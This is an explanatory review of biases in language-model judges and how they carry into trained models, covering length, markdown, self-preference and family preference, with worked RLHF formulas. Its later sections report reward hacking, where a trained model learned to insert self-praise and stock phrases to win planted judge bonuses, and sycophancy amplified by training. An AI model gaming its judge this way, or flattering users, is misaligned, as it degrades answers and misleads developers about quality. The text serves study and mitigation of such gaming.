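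Even so, the gap is hard to dismiss for the Gemini models. Soumik gives the human figure a margin of error of 13 points, which would allow a true rate of up to 70%, still well below 90%. The annotators also saw the markdown rendered as headings and bold type, while a language model reads the raw symbols, so if anything the display should have made markdown more attractive to the people than to the judges. These judges probably have a style bias of their own, but its size will remain uncertain until many more people have compared such pairs.

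Judges' preference for markdown may cause developers more trouble than their preference for length, because a model can easily add headings to every answer without changing the content.

### Jargon, flattery and vagueness

Length and format are the easiest features to measure, but judges may overweight others too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that preference models (both reward models and language models acting as judges) may overweight: length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness.

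In one study, researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then asked models and people to compare the versions. The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their preferences differed from people's in about 40%.

The researchers also examined existing preference labels. On average, the five features had a slightly negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a moderately positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). People mildly disliked what the model rewarded, so the model can't simply share their bias. But the averages combine very different features. An expert may welcome jargon that a beginner can't follow, whereas hardly anyone benefits from a vaguer answer.

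These results come from models from 2025 and earlier, and newer judges may do better on some of the features. They still suggest that, even if a judge had no preference for length, a model could raise its scores in other ways without giving better answers.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval, a popular early test that uses a language model judge, ranks models by how often the judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Developers could raise a model's rank by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

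The correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = quality gap + length weight × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + prompt term

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The tanh function limits the length difference to a range from −1 to 1, so an extremely long answer counts for little more than a very long one. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder for one model than for the other. The regression can estimate the length weight separately from the quality gap because the difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's varies across prompts.

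To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, keep the other terms, and average the predicted chances of winning across all prompts. Suppose a model's quality gap is 0.2, its length weight is 0.8, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. (In practice the length difference would have to vary for the regression to work.) If we ignore the prompt term, the log-odds of winning are 0.2 + 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.81, so the model wins 69% of the time. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2, and the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

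The correction made the ranking much harder to manipulate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or verbose moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge was giving length more weight than the voters did.

But the regression doesn't separate padding from useful content. If a model wins on certain prompts because its longer answers cover points that the baseline missed, the regression attributes some of that advantage to length, and the correction removes it.

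The correction also aims to remove the judge's preference for longer answers entirely, rather than match it to the preference of human readers. If people would choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the judge does so 65% of the time, setting the length term to zero removes the 10 points above 50% that they share as well as the 5 that are the judge's own. It removes a preference for markdown only to the extent that formatted answers are also longer, so a judge that favours headings can still favour a model that uses them in answers of ordinary length.

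## Do judges favour their own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because the quality of the outputs is hard to measure. If a strong model picks its own answers over a weaker model's in 80 of 100 pairs, it may be biased, or its answers may be better in those 80. A judge can also favour its own answers when nothing in the prompt shows which ones they are. For example, a judge that likes headings will often prefer its own answers if it also writes with headings.

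### From win rates to gold judgments

The win rates that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 were not enough to show whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers. A year later, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed self-recognition as a cause of such favouritism, and found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text (recounted in Chae, Kim and colleagues, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026).

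Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, object that win rates of this kind mix bias with quality. They start from the Bradley-Terry formula and add a term for the judge's bias towards its own answer:

chance that the judge picks its own answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(quality gap + bias))

An unbiased judge has a bias term of zero, so subtracting the win rate it gives from the win rate the real judge gives leaves only the effect of the bias. Chen and colleagues call this difference the DBG score. They use "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, in place of an unbiased judge.

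In one pair of models, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. It gave them a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, while the gold judgments gave them 54.5%. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave them only 50.0%, so the subtraction matters because Qwen would appear to favour itself if the two judges were compared only with each other.

Other models had large positive scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points in one comparison before it was trained to be an assistant, and 0.2 afterwards. Chen and colleagues also concluded that larger models are less biased, because Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1.

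The gold judgments are accurate enough to detect large effects but not small ones. On 100 prompts, human annotators gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 63% over its 8B sibling, and the gold judges gave it 66%. The annotators and gold judges agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. A DBG score of 2 points is smaller than the 3-point gap between their win rates.

The score also shrinks when one model wins nearly every time. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave itself the win in 93.0% of comparisons against a gold figure of 92.4%, a DBG score of 0.6. Another reasoning model, a 32B version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, gave itself 53.8% against 49.0%, a score of 4.8. The second score is eight times the first, but the second model's bias is only about twice as large. Solving the formula for the bias terms gives about 0.09 and 0.19, if the quality gap is treated as equal on all prompts.

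The biggest problem is that a judge can appear to favour itself when it is only guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B is a tiny model, and its opponent was Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time. If the gold judges picked those answers 8% of the time, the random judge would score 42 points (50 minus 8) without favouring itself.

### Does a judge favour its own mistakes over other models' mistakes?

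In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test for self-preference using questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than the opponent's. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. They then replace that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model, keep the opponent's answer, and ask the judge again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. They call this control the Evaluator Quality Baseline.

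Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers to mathematics problems. It gave them 54.1% of its vote, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. The difference of about 20 points is self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues used the test to rerun four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one.

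The earlier measure counted every vote a judge cast for its own answer when that answer was the worse one. Any judge that makes mistakes will cast some of these votes, so even a neutral judge would score above zero. The 89.6% reduction mainly shows how poor the earlier measure was. It is also an average over very different results, and some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' bad answers over its own.

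Judges' preference for their own answers can still be large after accounting for the baseline. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. "Excess" is this remaining preference, in percentage points.

| Judge | Vote for own inferior answer, AlpacaEval | Excess, AlpacaEval | Vote for own wrong answer, MMLU | Excess, MMLU |
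|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 | 52.8% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 | 67.6% | +17.1 |

On AlpacaEval, the raw votes fall as the models grow, which matches Chen and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased, but the excess rises. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave 49.8% of its vote to its own inferior answers and had an excess of −0.2, as expected from random guessing. The high DBG scores of small models were therefore probably due to guessing, and self-preference in this family grows with size.

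There is less evidence about the strongest judges because they make few mistakes to test. Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20 points in mathematics is based on 20 questions. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU, based on 58 questions, but −3.8 points in mathematics.

In the rerun of the study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-5 decided which news summaries were inferior. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, acting as judges, gave 47% to 50% of their vote to their own inferior summaries but 67% to 70% to other models' inferior summaries. This appears to reverse the original finding. But a competent judge shouldn't pick the worse summary more than half the time, whoever wrote it, so the result may only mean that GPT-5 and the older models judge summaries by different standards.

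### Twenty models and answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of ten, and the study treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three human experts sorted difficult cases into groups of equal quality and agreed with this classification on 79.8% of pairs.

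Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for an arbitrarily chosen answer when neither is its own

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Of the 17 models with a statistically significant bias, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers.

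The subtraction can't remove preferences for length and style, although Yang and colleagues state that it does. When neither answer is the judge's own, the choice of which one to count is arbitrary, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever kind of answer it prefers. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer 100% of the time. Its baseline would be 50%, so it would score +0.5 from length bias alone. If it always wrote the shortest answer, it would score −0.5. Claude's negative score may therefore reflect only a preference for a form of answer that it seldom writes.

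Yang and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their introduction that stronger models often have more self-preference. They also measured how often each model could identify the better of two clearly unequal answers. Of the 13 models that did so at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were close to neutral. Across all 20 models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.17 between this ability and self-preference, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

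The paper's breakdown by task type is unreliable. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's reported score is 0.124 overall but at least 0.336 on each of the three task types that make up 86% of the prompts.

Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models, Roytburg and colleagues found more, and Yang and colleagues found no clear trend. The trend within Qwen2.5 deserves the most weight, because the test controls for guesswork and the models differ mainly in size. A capable model from another company won't necessarily be equally biased.

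### Hidden authors and labelled authors

Chae and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to each choose 20 items that would make a good story from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Because every sentence came from the list, the selections contained none of the models' own phrasing. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

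With the authors hidden, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. At the other extreme, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than others'.

To separate bias from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for each judge's harshness and the quality of each model's selections. Self-preference was still 0.18 points with all ten judges, but it fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every selection one of two scores.

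There is a good reason to leave out the two judges, although dropping inconvenient results would normally be suspicious. A judge that gives everything nearly the same score will seem to favour its own selections if other judges rate those selections poorly. A second regression kept all ten judges and let the size of the bias differ between them. It also showed no significant self-preference on average, although individual judges varied widely.

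The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. They paired selections that a judge had rated about equally when the authors were hidden, and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Judges gave selections scores 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and the true author had no significant effect.

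All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but the gap did not always arise in the same way. Compared with unlabelled scoring, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own and left the others unchanged. GPT-5.5 left its scores for selections labelled as its own unchanged and lowered the others by 0.34. Six judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered the others.

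In a smaller test with 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

These results matter most when a developer tells a judge whose work it is grading, as happens when a model criticises and revises its own draft. Most judges used in training see answers without names, so the hidden-author test is the relevant one for them. But that test relies on choosing sentences from a list, while real answers are prose, so it may leave out the features that a judge would favour in its own writing.

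### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour answers from its own family, meaning models that the same developer built in a similar way. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One model from each family acted as a judge and never saw its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared the answers from each pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total.

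Their main contribution is to show which comparison to make. Comparing a judge's support for its own answers with its support for other models' answers largely measures quality. The Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers 16.0 percentage points more than the others, while the Yi judge supports Yi's answers 0.4 points less, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points, although the first method made one look very biased and the other neutral. This preference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average across the four was 6.7.

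The family effect could still reflect differences in quality that only the related judge notices. Awuni and colleagues therefore collected human verdicts on 400 pairs and repeated the analysis on the pairs where two annotators agreed. Adding the human verdict to the regression didn't reduce the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. The annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so the check is useful but imprecise.

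The judges also reversed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. Awuni and colleagues count a reversal as a tie, which hides any family preference on that pair. Among pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the family preference was 21.1 points. This subset is unrepresentative, with many more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the true size of the effect.

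Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar bias in newer judges on *PRIMEAPE*, where they could compare each judge with human annotators and unrelated judges on the same answers. The human choices help show whether answers from related models were simply better, and the unrelated judges' choices help show whether judges in general liked the style of those answers.

In nine of the twelve related pairs of judge and answering model, the judge showed an excess preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers by a GPT-4 model from June 2023. A shared developer doesn't guarantee a preference, however. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured the GPT-4 model's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

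The bias was largest on overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest on safety (1.7). Mikhailov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal, Rei and Martins that found a similar pattern in rubric grading, with stronger self-preference on criteria such as tone than on instruction following. Judges have less opportunity to favour related models when a criterion leaves little room for taste.

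The panel study and *PRIMEAPE* are the best evidence that people don't share the judge's bias. In both, the bias is roughly 5 to 10 points in most cases. This is smaller than some judges' preference for markdown, but it can decide a close comparison. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge related to a contestant reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

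### What would make a judge favour its own text?

The 2024 explanation, that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it, has the weakest support. It can't explain why GPT-5 would favour a 2023 model's answers, since GPT-5 didn't write them, and the panel judges never saw their own answers. At most, a judge might recognise the style of its model family. Recognition could still matter if it occurred, because the labelling experiment shows that judges treat work differently when a prompt calls it their own.

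A simpler possibility is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = e^−(average log-probability of each token)

In 2024 Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri attributed self-preference to judges favouring text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability.

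Awuni and colleagues measured the predictability of the first 400 characters of each answer. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When they added the difference in predictability to their regression, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Much of the family preference is therefore associated with predictability, but a significant part remains.

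This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. A judge may find an answer predictable because it makes the points the judge would have made, and prefer it for those points. To test for causation, an experiment would have to change an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

Chae and colleagues consider familiarity an unlikely cause in their data, because each model's selection of story items should have been familiar to it, yet had no advantage. But people had written all 200 sentences in advance, and the items a model prefers aren't necessarily easier for it to predict word by word. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about perplexity in prose.

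Shared errors are a third possible explanation. *Great Models Think Alike*, a 2025 paper by Goel, Struber and colleagues, found that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, according to Awuni and colleagues. A judge that makes the same mistake as the answering model will mark the mistake as correct. This could explain part of the self-preference on MMLU, where a model that answers a question wrongly is likely to repeat the mistake when it judges its own answer.

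However, shared errors can't be the full explanation. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated their test using only third-model answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's, the judges still favoured their own answers, though the results were less precise. On *PRIMEAPE*, judges from the same family agreed with each other hardly more than unrelated judges did (kappa 0.30 compared with 0.29), so belonging to a family doesn't by itself mean sharing its errors.

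To test the remaining explanation, style, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one "attractive" style. The DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. The experiment doesn't show whether the loss of a familiar style caused these drops. If the rewriting improved the weaker model's answers, the gold judges would have given that model more wins, and the DBG score of a judge that was partly guessing would have fallen anyway.

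Awuni and colleagues found no link between family preference and the overall similarity of the texts. But their measure captures broad meaning and style, and could miss habits such as using lists or hedging.

Predictability has the best direct evidence of the four. It overlaps with style and shared errors, because familiar phrasing and familiar mistakes both make a text easier to predict. The difference between predictability and authorship matters for training because a model can learn to write text that is predictable to its judge, even though it can't change who wrote its answers.

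### Résumés by people and by models

Job applicants use language models to write résumés, and employers use them to screen those résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that models consistently preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people. The preference persisted after controlling for content quality, and it was stronger in larger models.

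They report two measures of fairness. Statistical parity compares how often the judge selects each kind of résumé, and equal opportunity compares how often it does so when that résumé is the better one.

Suppose recruiters compare 100 pairs, each with a person's résumé and a model's version of it, and prefer the model's version in 60. One judge disagrees with the recruiters on a random fifth of the pairs. It selects the model's version 56 times and the person's 44 times, a parity gap of 12 points. Its equal-opportunity gap is zero, because it selects the résumé the recruiters preferred 80% of the time, whether a person or the model wrote it. A second judge selects the model's version in 58 of the 60 pairs where the recruiters preferred it and in 27 of the 40 where they didn't. It therefore selects the preferred résumé 97% of the time when the model wrote it, but only 33% of the time when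 a person did. Differences in quality can't explain this equal-opportunity gap of 64 points.

The larger bias in larger models is consistent with the Qwen2.5 results. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to stylistic features similar to their own. This explanation also fits the evidence on predictability.

A judge that prefers a résumé it wrote to one a person wrote may, however, favour AI writing in general. Models learn from much of the same text, and often from each other's outputs, so a model probably finds another model's prose more predictable than a person's. Only a comparison with other models' résumés can show how much of the preference is for the judge's own writing, and the study makes that comparison separately. Either preference puts applicants who write their own résumés at a disadvantage.

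There is no sign that judges favour text because they think an AI wrote it. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marioriyad, Rohban and Baghshah in which judges saw labels naming the kind of author. They rated text labelled as an expert's highest, followed by text labelled as human and then text labelled as a language model's. A preference for AI-written résumés therefore more likely comes from the wording than from a belief about who wrote them, and hiding the author's identity would not remove it.

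## By what steps can a judge's bias enter the model it trains?

A judge's bias reaches the trained model in two steps. The judge's verdicts give one kind of answer more reward than it deserves, and training then makes that kind of answer more common. Simple algebra describes both steps in an idealised case.

Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often, and the two kinds are equally good. Suppose also that a judge comparing one of each picks the long answer 60% of the time.

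### From a preference rate to a reward gap

Let p be the share of comparisons that the long answer wins, and let g be its reward minus the short answer's reward. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for g gives

g = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A neutral judge has a p of 0.5 and produces a gap of 0. The judge in the example produces a gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405.

### From a reward gap to a habit

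Let s₀ be the share of long answers before training, s the share after training, and t the weight of the KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues write as τ. Setting the short answer's reward at zero, training maximises

s × g − t × [s × ln(s ÷ s₀) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s) ÷ (1 − s₀))]

The first term is the average reward, and the bracket is the KL divergence from the starting model. At the maximum, a tiny increase in s adds exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

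s ÷ (1 − s) = [s₀ ÷ (1 − s₀)] × e^(g ÷ t)

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of a long answer by e^(g ÷ t). In the example the starting odds are 1. If t is 1, they become 1.5, and long answers make up 60% of the output. If t is 0.1, they become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and long answers make up 98%. The weaker penalty does little to prevent this, because writing only long answers would raise the average reward by 0.20 and incur a penalty of only 0.07.

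The table gives the result for several preference rates.

| Long answer wins | Reward gap | Long answers after training, t = 1 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.1, starting from 10% long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 60% | 14% |
| 53% | 0.120 | 53% | 77% | 27% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% | 87% |

Optimisation can thus turn a slight preference in the labels into something the model does nearly all the time. This also happens with human labels. If people pick the long answer 55% of the time, a model trained on their labels at t = 0.1 writes long answers 88% of the time. Replacing the judge with these people would remove only 10 of the 48 percentage points added by training on the judge's labels.

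Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied this reasoning to human raters who favour answers that agree with the user. They also tested the reasoning on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

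They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on the questions where agreement had earned higher rewards and reduced it on the others. This selection favours high-reward answers much as training does, though it doesn't change the model.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that fits them exactly, and training that runs until it reaches the best possible result. Shapira and colleagues make the same simplifying assumptions. Real training usually stops earlier, so the model moves toward 98% but may never reach it.

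The odds can still change by exactly e^(g ÷ t) when answers differ in quality. This happens if each reward is the answer's quality plus a fixed bonus for length, and quality varies in the same way among long and short answers. The result is less predictable when the reward distributions have different shapes. With a weak penalty, a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the rest, and Shapira and colleagues show that these answers can even reverse the direction of the change.

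The effect of t depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different trained models.

The starting balance also affects the result. At t = 1, the trained model reproduces the preference rate only because it started out giving long and short answers equally often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines starting splits as uneven as 99 to 1, where training can produce a model that almost never gives the minority answer, even if many people prefer it. The paper reports this effect in experiments on two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

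DPO has the same ideal result as training with a reward model, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes identity preference optimisation, which uses the probability of winning directly instead of converting it to log-odds. Against a random answer from the starting model, the long answer in the example wins 55% of the time and the short one 45%, a gap of 0.10. At t = 0.1 the bias would still grow, but long answers would reach 73% instead of 98%.

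### When the judge's score is the reward

Many developers now skip the Bradley-Terry step. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Kimi K2 learns from its own rubric-based pairwise comparisons, and Kimi K3 learns from a judge that writes a rubric and ranks the candidates through knockout comparisons. If a judge scores answers directly, g is the number of extra points it gives for the biased feature, and the second step is unchanged.

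Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, can amplify a judge's small biases. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are long, half are short, and their rewards differ only because the judge gives long answers a bonus. After this scaling, the long answers get +1 and the short ones −1, whether the bonus was 0.4 or 0.004. Differences in quality normally increase the standard deviation and so reduce the bonus's effect, which should therefore be strongest when the answers are about equally good.

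### Which biases can a model learn?

Randomizing the order of the answers keeps a model from exploiting a judge's position bias, but the bias still weakens the training signal. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of AI feedback, tested three PaLM 2 judges by swapping the order of the answers. The largest judge picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%. If these judges go by position alone in those pairs and pick the better answer 90% of the time in the rest, then with random order the better answer would win 83% of comparisons under the largest judge and 68% under the smallest. The reward gap between better and worse answers, in log-odds, would fall from 2.20 without position bias to 1.57 with the largest judge and 0.74 with the smallest.

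The order in which the judge sees the answers has to be random. If a developer always lists one model's answers first and that model writes longer answers, a judge that favours the first position will produce labels that favour longer answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found one judge whose score on a test set changed by 46 points with the order of the answers. The paper's training method shuffles the order whenever it collects rewards.

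A model does, however, control the length and style of its answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily a model learns such features by adding known biases to a judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on rubric scores from a larger model, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset.

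The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The damage was worst for self-praise on the health data, where the model's score on HealthBench, a medical test, fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. A model trained without the bonus scored 47.4.

Exploitation began much earlier for features that were already as common in good answers as in bad ones. In the health runs, it began at step 68 for phrases of blessing, which fit this description, and at step 460 for self-praise, which was rarer in good answers. There were only six runs, but the pattern held within both datasets. It suggests that a length bias would spread quickly, because longer answers are often better.

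Varying the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 had little effect on how fast the behaviour spread once it had started. GRPO's rescaling may explain this. The ideal formula shows how the final share depends on the size of the bonus, but not how quickly training reaches it.

Self-preference can affect the labels only through differences among the candidate answers. When the model being trained writes all of them, a bonus for authorship cancels out, but the judge can still favour answers that resemble its own writing, such as text to which it assigns high probability. When the candidates come from several models, including the judge, the labels can favour the judge's writing more directly.

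The effect is less obvious when a model judges itself. Suppose the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model and adds c × ln(the answer's probability under that model) to each answer's score. The formula for the best trained model then raises every starting probability to the power 1 + c ÷ t and rescales the results to add up to one. If c equals t, two possible answers with starting probabilities of 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31%. The model would give its most likely answers even more often, so its answers would become less varied.

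### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Even many random errors don't reverse a preference. If someone flips 40% of the labels at random, an answer that should win 90% of comparisons still wins 58%. Xia and colleagues describe their labels as biased, but they flipped 40% of them at random and then corrected a fifth of the dataset, which left about 32% of the labels wrong. A model trained with DPO on these labels to write positive film reviews still beat its starting point 84% of the time, compared with 96% for a model trained on the original labels.

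Random error can create an accidental preference in a small dataset, but more labels shrink it. With 1,000 comparisons, a neutral judge could pick the long answer 53.1% of the time by luck (the edge of the 95% range). At t = 0.1, training would turn that into 78% long answers. With 100,000 comparisons, equally bad luck would give 50.3%, which training would turn into 53%. For the biased judge, a larger dataset only brings the result closer to 98%.

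A bias can enter training even if it affects only some labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that distressing work may shift what human raters prefer, and trace how such a shift would enter training. For illustration, if 20% of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, the overall rate moves from 50% to 53%, and collecting more labels does not correct it. The same arithmetic applies to a judge that decides by length only when two answers are close.

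Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate how much information is lost when raters influence or resemble one another. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The problem is worse when a single judge labels a whole dataset, since no other rater's biases can offset its own.

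Some errors persist because the developer can't detect them from the data. If the longer answer is also the better one in nearly every pair, a reward for length and a reward for quality explain the labels equally well. Lamparth and colleagues note that this ambiguity doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The developer needs pairs in which the longer answer is not the better one.

### Over-optimisation

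In the worked example, long and short answers are equally good, so the trained model becomes wordier without getting worse. In practice, rewarding a biased feature eventually harms quality. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" from answers of 200 and 400 words may apply the rule to answers of 2,000 words, which few readers would prefer. The reward then keeps rising while answer quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

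*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by training models against one reward model and scoring them with another, the "gold" model, that stood in for people. A curve fitted to such results has the form

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks where ln d = a ÷ b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7, and is back to zero when it reaches about 55.

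*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

It is harder to predict where a model's real quality will peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work often took the reward model as given and didn't examine how far a particular set of preference labels lets a model move before that quality declines.

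Over-optimisation also occurs when a language model judge supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

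Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary judge bias can't explain this, because a judge that is always harsh or lenient by the same amount would raise or lower the whole curve without changing its shape. They concede that Claude's errors might change as the answers change. However, the late answers had become repetitive and template-like, which supports their view that quality really fell.

The two phases probably occur because the model runs out of ways to raise its reward by giving better answers. By the last third of the medical run, it was earning 98% of the available reward on its training questions. When the judge scores nearly every answer highly, much of the remaining difference in reward may come from the judge's mistakes.

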